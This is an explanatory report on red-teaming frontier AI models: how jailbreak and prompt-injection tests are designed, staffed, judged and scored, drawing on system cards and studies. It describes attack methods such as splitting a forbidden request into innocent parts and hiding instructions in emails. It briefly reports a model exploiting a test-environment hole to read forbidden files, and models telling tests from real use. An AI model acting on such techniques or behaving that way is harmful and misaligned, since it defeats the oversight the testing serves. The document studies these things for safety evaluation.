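# Human red-teaming in frontier AI safety evaluations and how it is reported

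## What human red-teaming is and what it tests

Human red-teaming means having people deliberately try to make an AI system produce harmful output or take harmful actions, so that its developer can measure or fix the weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a language model it released in September 2026, describes a typical case. Testers from a contractor, Trajectory Labs, tried to get the model to reproduce working attacks (exploits) on publicly documented software flaws. The model's protections blocked requests that stated this goal, so in other attempts the testers split the job into small parts that each looked innocent. They reported 11 possible successes, but Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that Fable 5.1 alone had not produced a working exploit in any of them.

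Anthropic reported this in a *system card*, a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety and capability tests. *Safeguards* are the measures that stop misuse: the refusals a developer trains into the model, the rules on who gets access, the monitoring of use, and *classifiers*, which are separate AI systems that screen requests or replies and block those they rate as dangerous. A *jailbreak* is one or more inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that works across most or all of a set of forbidden requests, although developers set the threshold differently. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests.

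The *judge* is the person or AI model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Here the developer, Anthropic, judged attacks on its own product. One of the 11 candidates involved finding and patching the flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. Six more produced no working exploit. The other four did produce one, but a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. A judge who asked whether Fable 5.1 had made the attacker's work easier might well have counted those four differently. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided, but this is not a test result.

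Attacks can also come from someone other than the user. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) reads during a task, and the agent then follows them. The usual score for any kind of attack is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. An ASR means little unless the reader knows what counted as one attack, which could be a single message or an afternoon's work on one goal. *ASR at k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same goal succeeds. On a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, Fable 5.1 had an ASR of 0.1% at one attempt and 1.0% at fifteen.

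### Three activities under one name

Practitioners do not agree on what red-teaming covers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines red-teaming broadly as testing a system "by methodically probing it as an adversary would" and says its boundaries remain fuzzy. Some interviewees in *Organization Matters* (2025) described their job as standing in for malicious hackers, while those employed at technology companies described more interpretive work, closer to assessing how a system responds and how people deal with it. Developers' reports use the term for at least three activities, which support quite different conclusions.

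*Safeguard testing* checks whether a system's protections hold. Testers get a protected system and a set of forbidden tasks, as Trajectory Labs did. A single success proves that the protections can be bypassed, but a failure shows only that this team did not find a way with the methods and time it had. Seventy-four hours is under two working weeks for one person, whereas the public will have months. Anthropic is fairly open about this limitation. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1, but says in the same passage that it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

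*Capability probing* tests how much the model could contribute to serious harm without safeguards. Developers use a *helpful-only model*, a version trained without refusals. Anthropic had specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence work out catastrophic scenarios with such a version, and then rate its "uplift" from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). They also rated each scenario's feasibility from 0 to 3. None of the specialists gave the model an uplift rating of 4. The biologists' median uplift rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

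Ratings like these help assess how severe a safeguard failure would be, but not how likely one is. They also depend on the rater. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't know how carried the errors forward. The chemists' wide disagreement suggests that a small panel gives a rough impression more than a measurement. The helpful-only version also refused or underperformed occasionally, which could lower scores, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

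*Open-ended search* has no fixed list of forbidden goals. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes its aim as coverage, meaning a view of a system's entire "harm surface". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of what this kind of search finds. Testers found that GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice, and that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in variants of Base64, a standard way of encoding data as characters. Similarly, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1, a less restricted configuration of the same model as Fable 5.1, exploit a hole in its test environment to read files it should not have reached, which the company's internal evaluations had not caught.

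A finding of this sort shows that a fault exists but not how common it is, because there is no defined set of attempts from which to calculate a rate. If testers find nothing, that result is hard to interpret. Findings are mostly valuable for the follow-up work they make possible. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turned testers' prompts into repeatable automated evaluations, so that the company could check each new version for problems a tester had once found by chance.

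### What is under test

Michael Feffer and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), proposed a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise. The first questions are which artifact the exercise evaluates and what guardrails that artifact already has. The answer can be unclear for current models because one set of model weights (the numbers that training produces) can reach users in several forms.

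The *bare model* is what a programmer gets through the developer's interface (the API) with no classifiers and no system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. It still refuses many requests because training put those refusals into the weights; only a helpful-only model lacks them. The *model with classifiers* adds separate software that can block a request the model itself would have answered. The *finished product*, such as a chat website or a browser assistant, adds the system prompt, checks on what an agent may do, monitoring and the power to close accounts. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testing an early version without mitigations helps a developer understand the underlying capabilities, but later changes may make the findings obsolete. Testing the released product shows the whole safety profile, but only after the public already has it.

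Anthropic ran several tests on Fable 5.1 with fewer and with more protections, and the differences are large.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Fewer protections | More protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in a single message: share of harmless replies | Fixed set of prompts | 94.67% (no system prompt) | 99.53% (system prompt added) |
| Conversations about suicide and self-harm: share handled appropriately | User simulated by an AI model | 60% (no system prompt) | 94% (system prompt added) |
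| Prompt injection in a web browser: share of attacks that succeeded | Professional red-teamers | 2.64% (no injection safeguards) | 0% (injection probes and a check on actions) |

The two conversational tests added only written instructions, and the classifiers were off throughout. The browser test shows why a second layer helps. One safeguard inspects the material coming into the model and another inspects the action going out, so an attack that fools the model must also get past both. The attacks behind the browser test's zero came from tests against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to Fable 5.1. The result shows that existing attacks failed against the new defences, but not that a person adapting to those defences would fail.

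Adding layers of safeguards can also make a system less safe. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cyberattack, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In a prompt-injection test on coding tasks with Gray Swan's automated attacker, 9.77% of attacks succeeded where the older model had taken over, and none succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This isn't a fair comparison of the two models, because the classifier decided which requests each one answered. But it does show that a safeguard against cyberattacks sent requests to a model that was vulnerable to prompt injection. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) write in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that, in computer security generally, components that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, and proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure components.

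The same hand-over makes it harder to say which model a tester has tested. Anthropic found that the earlier Claude Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its classifiers passed those tasks to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

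### Who attacks, and with what

Developers use several kinds of testers. *Staff* are available early and can see confidential material, and Ahmad and colleagues cite this as a reason to use them where intellectual property or legal concerns rule out outsiders. Developers recruit *crowd workers* through online platforms, usually for small tasks and without regard to special knowledge. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) used 324 of them, and Anthropic still uses crowd workers for adversarial testing. *Domain experts*, like the virologists above, can judge whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. *Contracted firms*, such as Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, sell adversarial testing as a service. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts against Fable 5.1.

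*Bounty hunters* respond to a *bug bounty*, a standing offer to pay outsiders for weaknesses they find. *Government institutes*, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models and help build tests; both worked with Gray Swan and model developers on the prompt-injection benchmark. An *external tester* is any person or organisation outside the developer, whether or not the developer pays them, so external testers are not necessarily independent. How a developer selects and instructs all these testers affects what they find.

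*Automated red-teaming* is the same search carried out by software, usually another AI model. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) describes a basic form, in which one language model writes test inputs, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. Newer attackers propose an attack, observe the reply and revise. Anthropic's internal version instructs a helpful-only model to behave like a human red-teamer and gives it a concrete goal inside a sealed computing environment. The attacker may call the target up to 400 times. When the safeguards block it, it is notified and can rewind the conversation to an earlier point to try another route. At the end, a program checks whether the attacker achieved the goal.

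Many of these systems still use human work. Gray Swan trains its attacker partly on techniques from its public competitions, and people devised the browser attacks in the table above, which Anthropic then replayed automatically. Ahmad and colleagues call such combinations mixed methods, in which people write a first set of prompts and a model generates more from them.

### From war games to classifiers

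*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with red as the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators attack classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested extending the practice to AI, mainly for security.

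Red-teamers can attack a language model by talking to it, without breaking into a system as a hacker would. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues recruited crowd workers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to "make the AI behave badly". After every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave the researchers training data as well as attacks. At the end, the worker rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. The workers did not know which of several models they had been talking to. The study collected 38,961 attacks. Models trained on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while plain models showed no such trend.

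In the study, merely prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless did not make it significantly harder to attack than a plain model, although such prompting had appeared effective in the researchers' earlier tests with fixed questions. This is probably the study's best argument for using live attackers, who can change their approach when a question fails.

Crowd workers could find insults and bad advice but were less suited to questions about pathogens or network intrusion. Ahmad and colleagues report that for GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI prioritised outside experts in the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour. The same year, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted a mass public red-teaming exercise. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming lost something as it spread, because military red teams questioned whole plans and the assumptions behind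 them, while AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a model that has already been built.

The results then began to shape how companies release their models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced one model in two versions, with classifiers that divert some queries from the public version to a weaker model. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Testers in 2026 therefore face several layers of defence rather than the single model that testers faced in 2022,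 and they share the work with automated attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could stay hidden until after release. The crowd workers did not report this difficulty.

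## How testers are chosen, instructed and paid

A developer makes most of the decisions that shape a red-teaming exercise before anyone attacks the model. It decides which dangers to look for, whom to invite, which version of the model to give them and what to tell them. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this with external testers. Their account is useful because it covers the whole sequence, but it is a company's description of its own practice, and they did not test whether other choices would have led to different findings. Researchers have since tested some of these choices, and the results only partly support the usual advice.

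### The steps of an exercise

Planning starts with a *threat model*, which sets out who might cause what harm, and to whom. OpenAI's internal teams usually write the first version because they have seen the early test results and know which abilities to expect. They also consider earlier problems with the company's content rules and the likely uses of the product. Ideally, each area of testing comes with questions, such as whether the model changes the speed, cost or expertise that a cyberattack requires. Outside testers can add to these questions or change them. However, the first version of the threat model guides which specialists OpenAI invites, so an area that nobody inside the company considered may have no specialist to raise it.

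The choice of testers depends on the product. OpenAI sought scientists and security specialists to test GPT-4, but for DALL-E 3, an image generator, it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and with biased or unrepresentative images. Ahmad and colleagues add that the best mix of testers may also vary in education, gender, age, location and language. They value outsiders partly because their independence reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. But many outsiders have research or business interests of their own, and early access to a model may give them an unfair lead over competitors. OpenAI lists this as an unsolved problem.

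OpenAI decides which version of the model the testers get. A version from before the final stages of training is harder to use and less helpful, so testers may underestimate what the finished model can do. A late version with safeguards may still lack the monitoring and account bans that accompany a public release, so an attack that succeeds in testing might fail, or at least be noticed, after release.

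The instructions describe the model, its existing safeguards, the areas to prioritise and how to record results. When OpenAI is looking for unknown risks, it often leaves testers free to explore. In more structured exercises, the domains and threat models are set in advance. The interface also affects how people test. Direct access through the API lets a tester run many prompts with a script, while the ordinary chat window comes closest to how the public will use the product. OpenAI has also used special feedback platforms, where testers can compare several replies side by side and answer fixed questions about them.

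Testers then document each finding, usually in a set format. A typical record contains the prompt and reply (or the whole conversation), the type of problem, a risk rating and the reasons for that rating. The reasons are useful because someone who did not take part has to judge the finding later. Ahmad and colleagues expect this to become harder as conversations get longer and models use images, sound and outside tools.

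OpenAI judges a finding by checking whether one of its policies covers it and, if so, whether the model broke that policy. If no policy applies, the company must decide whether to write one or change how it wants the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. Because OpenAI sets the policies, it can reasonably decide, under its own rules, that something a tester reported as harmful is not a failure. A finding can also be both a safety risk and a product fault. When GPT-4o imitated users' voices, it created a risk of fraud and also failed to keep to its preset voice.

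Some findings lead directly to a fix. Testers of an earlier DALL-E system got around its filter for sexual content with "visual synonyms", and OpenAI strengthened the filter before release. Other findings become automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts that testers had written about misinformation, sexual content and self-harm, and had GPT-4 generate more like them. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes users' requests to the image generator refused these prompts or reworded them sufficiently. Such a test costs less than another human exercise, but it covers only the kinds of problems that testers thought of.

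### What instructions tell attackers

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) first reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 38 used human attackers and 190 were automated. Three of the researchers coded the instructions and found that they differed on thirteen dimensions, including length, how narrowly they name the harm, whether they give examples or define what counts as harmful, what expertise they require, and how much time and pay they offer.

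Instructions range from a single line to more than 500 words. Some cover any bad behaviour, as Anthropic's did in 2022, while others name one risk and divide it into subcategories. Human attackers had between thirty minutes and two weeks. According to Feffer and colleagues, two exercises that test the same system for the same type of harm may give testers almost entirely different instructions.

People and AI attackers also receive different instructions. Instructions for people usually start with the goal, may suggest topics or strategies, and often set limits. In one security exercise, the organisers asked professionals to work as they would for a client, and to document destructive actions but not carry them out. Instructions for AI attackers typically assign a role, such as expert red-teaming assistant, and specify the output format. They often add that no legal or ethical rules apply,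 probably because the attacking model's own safety training would otherwise make it refuse. Human attackers' results are mostly judged afterwards, whereas many automated attackers receive a score after each attempt and use it to write the next one.

The review covers only what organisers chose to publish. Some withheld their instructions to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. At live events, organisers may also have explained things in person that no report mentions.

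### Do instructions change the findings?

In a 2022 Anthropic study, Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions open to encourage creativity. The models' training data included Python code, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs. The published data also lacked attacks that asked a model to play a malevolent character, which had worked when the researchers tested the models informally. They thought that using more domain experts, or stating in the instructions that requests for harmful code were allowed, might have produced such requests, but they were unsure how to balance this against creativity.

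In *STAR*, by contrast, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used software to assemble separate instructions for each conversation from up to five elements: the rule to break, how aggressively to attack, the kind of use to imitate, a topic the tester chose and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target. In January 2024, 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations with a Google model this way.

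Because the software combined the elements at random, the researchers could later check for weaknesses in particular combinations. They found no significant differences by race alone or by gender alone, but the model reproduced stereotypes more often about some groups of women of colour than about white men. An open-ended exercise could easily miss a pattern like this, because nobody would ensure that each group received enough attacks.

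Weidinger and colleagues also compared their conversations with those from the 2022 Anthropic study and the 2023 public exercise at DEF CON, and with real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. They sorted samples from all four sources into twenty themes. Their own data concentrated on gender, race and medicine, as the instructions intended. Anthropic's open instructions had produced many requests for help with malicious acts, and the DEF CON exercise had produced many attempts to get passwords and personal data. Open instructions therefore did not give noticeably broader coverage, but the comparison used existing datasets on different models, so it did not isolate the effect of the instructions.

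In the same comparison, advice and recommendations accounted for 954 of the 3,165 flagged user conversations in the sample (about 30%), but only 88 of the 11,626 in the three red-teaming datasets combined (less than 1%). Some of this gap arises because users flag replies that are merely unhelpful, and because they could do things that testers could not, such as upload documents. Even so, people who set out to break a model seem to spend little time on the ordinary questions where users run into trouble.

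### The framing experiment

After their review, Feffer and colleagues ran a controlled test of instructions, using an AI model in place of human attackers. They took five real sets of instructions written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) and at three levels of precision. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that area, the middle one narrowed it to loss of life, and the most precise added a request for instructions to make a particular poison.

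This gave 45 versions. For each, the same attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks and refined them with PAIR, a standard automated red-teaming method. The researchers ran the attacks against five models with publicly available weights. Of the 22,500 attacks in total, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each reply from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

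| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Precision in naming the harm | Broad 18.3%, medium 16.1%, precise 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four properties had a statistically significant effect. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary and may trigger a refusal. They also suggest that short instructions let the attacker use what it already knows and long ones add useful context, while medium ones do neither well. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

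More precise instructions lowered the attack success rate for autonomy and physical harm, but for psychological harm the most precise version had the highest rate, at 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad wording and only about 5% with either narrower wording. Naming a severe harm probably triggered refusals that vaguer requests avoided. An organiser who specifies a danger that models are well guarded against may therefore get a reassuring result partly because of the wording.

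Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of model under test, but this holds only for the five targets they started with, which were similarly easy to attack. After adjusting for other variables, they estimated that a typical change of target model shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.31, a change in the area of harm by 1.24, and a change of template by 1.16. When they added a proprietary frontier model, the factor for a change of model rose from 1.31 to about 5.7. The model therefore matters far more than the instructions when a weakly protected model is compared with a well-protected one.

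The researchers report that their main findings held up with the frontier model as target and as attacker, but the detailed results are more mixed. Against the frontier model alone, length had no detectable effect, although it had been the strongest predictor in the main experiment. With a frontier model as the attacker, examples and definitions were no longer clearly significant at first, but became so after the researchers stopped adjusting for differences between templates. They dropped the adjustment because each template either has examples or does not, which makes it hard to separate the effect of examples from other differences between templates. Without the adjustment, however, those other differences could be responsible for the results.

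The main experiment shares this weakness, as the researchers recognise. Only two of the five templates contained examples and only two defined the harm, so the comparisons rest on very few original texts. Greater precision also changed the subject. In the autonomy category, the broad version was about people's ability to make their own decisions, while the most precise one asked for a long passage from a copyrighted novel. All the attackers were simulated, so the experiment cannot show whether a human tester would ignore a clumsy definition or get bored with a long text.

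The experiment is fairly good evidence that wording can change an AI attacker's success rate by several percentage points, but it is little help in deciding how to write instructions for people. A success rate can still be informative without its instructions when the differences between models are large, so Feffer and colleagues overstate the problem when they call such rates uninterpretable. Their recommendation to publish the instructions is still sensible, as is their alternative of describing them on the thirteen dimensions where the text could help attackers.

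### Skill and expertise

Testers differ widely in how many attacks they produce and how well those attacks work. In the 2022 study, about 50 of the 324 crowd workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how good each worker was at getting harmful replies and found that some were particularly effective and others were not. Their main results on model size and training held up when they controlled for these differences. But the number of testers is a poor guide to the effort behind an exercise, because one with 300 participants may in practice reflect the habits of a few dozen.

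One argument for using domain experts is that other testers may not be able to tell whether a model's answers are right. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and it was unclear whether those workers could judge the answers. The researchers suggested bringing in specialist organisations for such subjects. Ahmad and colleagues expect the problem to grow, since testers will need more knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models. Neither paper measured how much more experts find than other testers. Experts may also need looser instructions than crowd workers. Weidinger and colleagues warn that their detailed assignments could prevent specialists from using what they know, and suggest offering the assignments as starting points.

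Even on everyday subjects, people often disagree about whether an attack worked. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rate the attacker's success on the same five-point scale the attacker had used. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the full scale, 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure, and 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. The researchers called these levels of agreement poor to fair.

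More detailed rules did not solve the problem. In the 2024 Google study, judges had a specific rule for each conversation and still reached only 0.50 on a similar measure. Some disputed whether a fictional story that contained stereotypes broke the rule. Others blamed the attacker when the model had followed the rule at first and broke it only after being tricked. When two judges disagreed widely, Weidinger and colleagues showed both judges' written reasons to a third person, who added and explained a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. This shows why people disagreed, but it takes a lot of time. Participants spent 1,622 hours on judging, slightly more than the 1,614 hours they spent on the attacks.

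### Does a more diverse team find more?

Many researchers recommend diverse teams because they think people tend to base their attacks on what they know from their own lives. Weidinger and colleagues tested one version of this idea. They planned for half of the attacks on a demographic group to come from members of that group and half from other people, expecting members to know the relevant slurs and stereotypes better.

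The members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for the others. When any broken rule counted, the figures were 41% and 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The judges' backgrounds did make a difference, at least for hate speech. Judges from the targeted group found that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other judges. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. (The paper also gives a combined rate for judges from outside the group, as 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Neither is consistent with a rate of 41% for each rule, so the separate figures are safer to use.) Judges from the group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often gave the model credit for a refusal or a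 disclaimer.

A more diverse panel of judges may therefore record more hate speech even if no one has found a new attack. Whether the additional cases are real failures depends partly on values, since there is no neutral standard to check them against. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people targeted by hate speech have the best claim to decide, and that a majority vote would hide their view. A developer that accepts this argument should choose judges from the targeted groups, even if this makes the model's score worse.

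The most important argument for diverse attackers is that, given a free choice of target, they would think of harms that a more uniform team would overlook. The experiment could not test this because the researchers told everyone which group to attack. The 2022 study could not settle it either, because Ganguli and colleagues collected the demographic data anonymously and so could not link it to the attacks. Of the 115 workers who completed the survey, 94 described themselves as white and only one as Hispanic. It is reasonable to expect such a group to have blind spots, but on this evidence the claim that diverse attackers find more is still a plausible assumption.

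The same problem is more acute for language and country. The 2022 and 2024 studies both recruited only people in the United States, and Weidinger and colleagues attacked their model only in English. They recognise that this doesn't show how the model fails elsewhere, and they cite research in which attackers used less common languages to jailbreak GPT-4. Some more recent exercises have covered other languages and countries. The human exercises reviewed by Feffer and colleagues include one from Spanish and Basque perspectives, one covering several Asia-Pacific countries, and one in which Koreans who had experienced a particular stereotype attacked chatbots on that subject. The review compares how organisers instructed their testers but doesn't compare how much each team found.

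Testers of GPT-4o spoke with a range of voices and accents, and OpenAI used the recordings to build tests of whether the model performs and refuses consistently across them. A mixed team is therefore useful even if it is no better than a uniform one at getting past the model's safeguards, because developers need such data to test for unequal treatment.

### Pay

Pay varies widely. In 2022, most of Anthropic's crowd workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They could complete at least two sets an hour, and so earn at least California's minimum wage of $15. A smaller group from another platform received $20 an hour. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, payments ranged from $38 for a brief session in a Korean study to $2,000 for ten hours' work by security professionals. Competitions also offer prize money.

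Paying per task can affect the quality of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused a fill-in-the-blank request for insults, changing only the filled-in words. They attribute this to the payment system, which let workers earn more by finishing faster. The Google researchers instead paid for time, at or above the local living wage, so that nobody had a reason to rush. This seems the better arrangement, but neither team ran an experiment on pay, so the link between paying per task and repetitive attacks is untested.

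Wages are also a small part of the total cost. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on crowd workers, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Saving money on testers is probably not worth much if the result is thousands of near-identical attacks.

### Confidentiality

Ahmad and colleagues favor secrecy because testers may see a company's intellectual property or discover a jailbreak that would help malicious users if it became known. They recommend information controls, strict access rules and responsible disclosure. A confidentiality agreement can impose such rules on outside testers, but it can also make it harder for them to contradict the developer's account in public, which weakens the independence OpenAI wants from them. Ahmad and colleagues offer no data on how secrecy affects what testers find or later feel able to say.

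Other teams have been more open, within limits. Ganguli and colleagues told their workers that transcripts might be published without names, then released the data after removing what looked like personal information. They said few organisations do this because the material is offensive and may reveal embarrassing details about a product. The Google researchers promised their testers that everything they wrote would stay private. They also kept the exact wording of the company's content rules secret and published only simplified versions in their examples, so outsiders can see how the exercise worked but cannot fully check its verdicts.

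### Harm to testers

Red-teaming requires people to think like attackers and read material that may be disturbing. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups, and recommend mental-health support, fair pay and informed consent. They do not report how common such harm is or whether these measures prevent it.

In their 2022 study, Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about the content and let them choose subjects they felt able to handle. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and could talk to each other and the research staff in a shared chat channel. After ten tasks, they could fill in a survey about how often they had felt various emotions. They generally reported low levels of negative emotion and higher levels of positive emotion, and some described the work as fun.

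This is encouraging but limited. The survey was voluntary, and anyone who found the work upsetting may have stopped before the tenth task. The company that ran the exercise also ran the survey, which covered crowd workers reading fairly short conversations, not people who spend months on violent or sexual material. The Google study gave testers rest periods and a way to opt out, but its main findings are about the model, not how the testers felt. More recent research by Alice Qian and colleagues, which Feffer and colleagues cite, looks at how organisers should tell crowd workers about the risks before they accept such a task.

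The recommendation to use people who are sensitive judges of harmful content also conflicts with the recommendation to protect testers from harm. If members of a targeted group are the most sensitive judges of hate speech, a developer that wants good judgements will send them the worst of it, yet OpenAI considers them the people most at risk of harm. Automated attackers reduce the number of people who have to write such material, but people still have to read the results. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked the output of their own simulation.

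## How attack success is counted

An attack success rate reduces the transcripts of a red-teaming exercise to one number. That number is meaningful only if its publisher has specified what counts as one attack (a message, a conversation, a goal or a tester), the number of attempts, the judge, and how much harm the judge requires before calling an attack successful.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Four testers each try the same five forbidden goals, with one conversation per goal and ten messages per conversation, for a total of 20 conversations and 200 messages. The model gives six replies with some harmful detail, spread over four conversations. Three testers succeed on the same goal, and one of them also succeeds on a second goal. Only two of the six replies contain complete instructions, and two different testers get them on the goal where three succeeded.

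| Unit | Success means some harmful detail | Success means complete instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 6 of 200 (3%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Conversation | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Goal | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Tester | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

All eight rates are arithmetically correct, so a developer could report 1% and a critic 75% from the same transcripts.

### Units and thresholds in published results

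In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports the results of some prompt-injection tests both per attempt and per scenario. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without injection safeguards, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Safeguards cut the rate per attempt to 2.05%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. The rate per attempt is useful for estimating how many one-off attacks will get through, while the scenario count is closer to the position of an attacker who needs only one success and can keep trying.

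Counting successes by scenario instead of by attempt can reverse a ranking. In tests where the agent operated a computer screen, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Fable 5.1 looks better by attempts, but its two failures were in different scenarios and all five of Opus 5's were in one, so Opus 5 looks better by scenarios. Anthropic sensibly treats the difference as noise.

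An attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before submitting it for judging. Participants made 271,588 tries, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers divide successes by tries, which gives a success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate per try of the 13 models, at 0.5%, but participants still succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

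Most scenarios in that competition also counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. About 16% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the check for the harmful action. Roughly half of those also passed the check for concealment, which gave the published rate of 8.5%. The 16% figure may be the relevant one for a user whose data has already been lost.

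The threshold for success matters just as much in small exercises. Of Trajectory Labs' 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1, four count if a break requires a working exploit, and none count if Fable 5.1 must have produced the exploit alone.

Some attack goals are barely harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. A test that counts answers to such prompts as successful attacks will produce a high success rate however accurate its judge is.

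Researchers must also decide how to count requests that get no answer. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran the same automated search against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The search succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. But Fable 5 answered only 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that each model answered, the success rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. The first pair of rates describes the service an attacker meets, including the effect of anything that blocks a reply. The second pair suggests that Fable 5's advantage came mostly from replying less often.

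### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a goal has the same chance *p* of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success, ASR at *k*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

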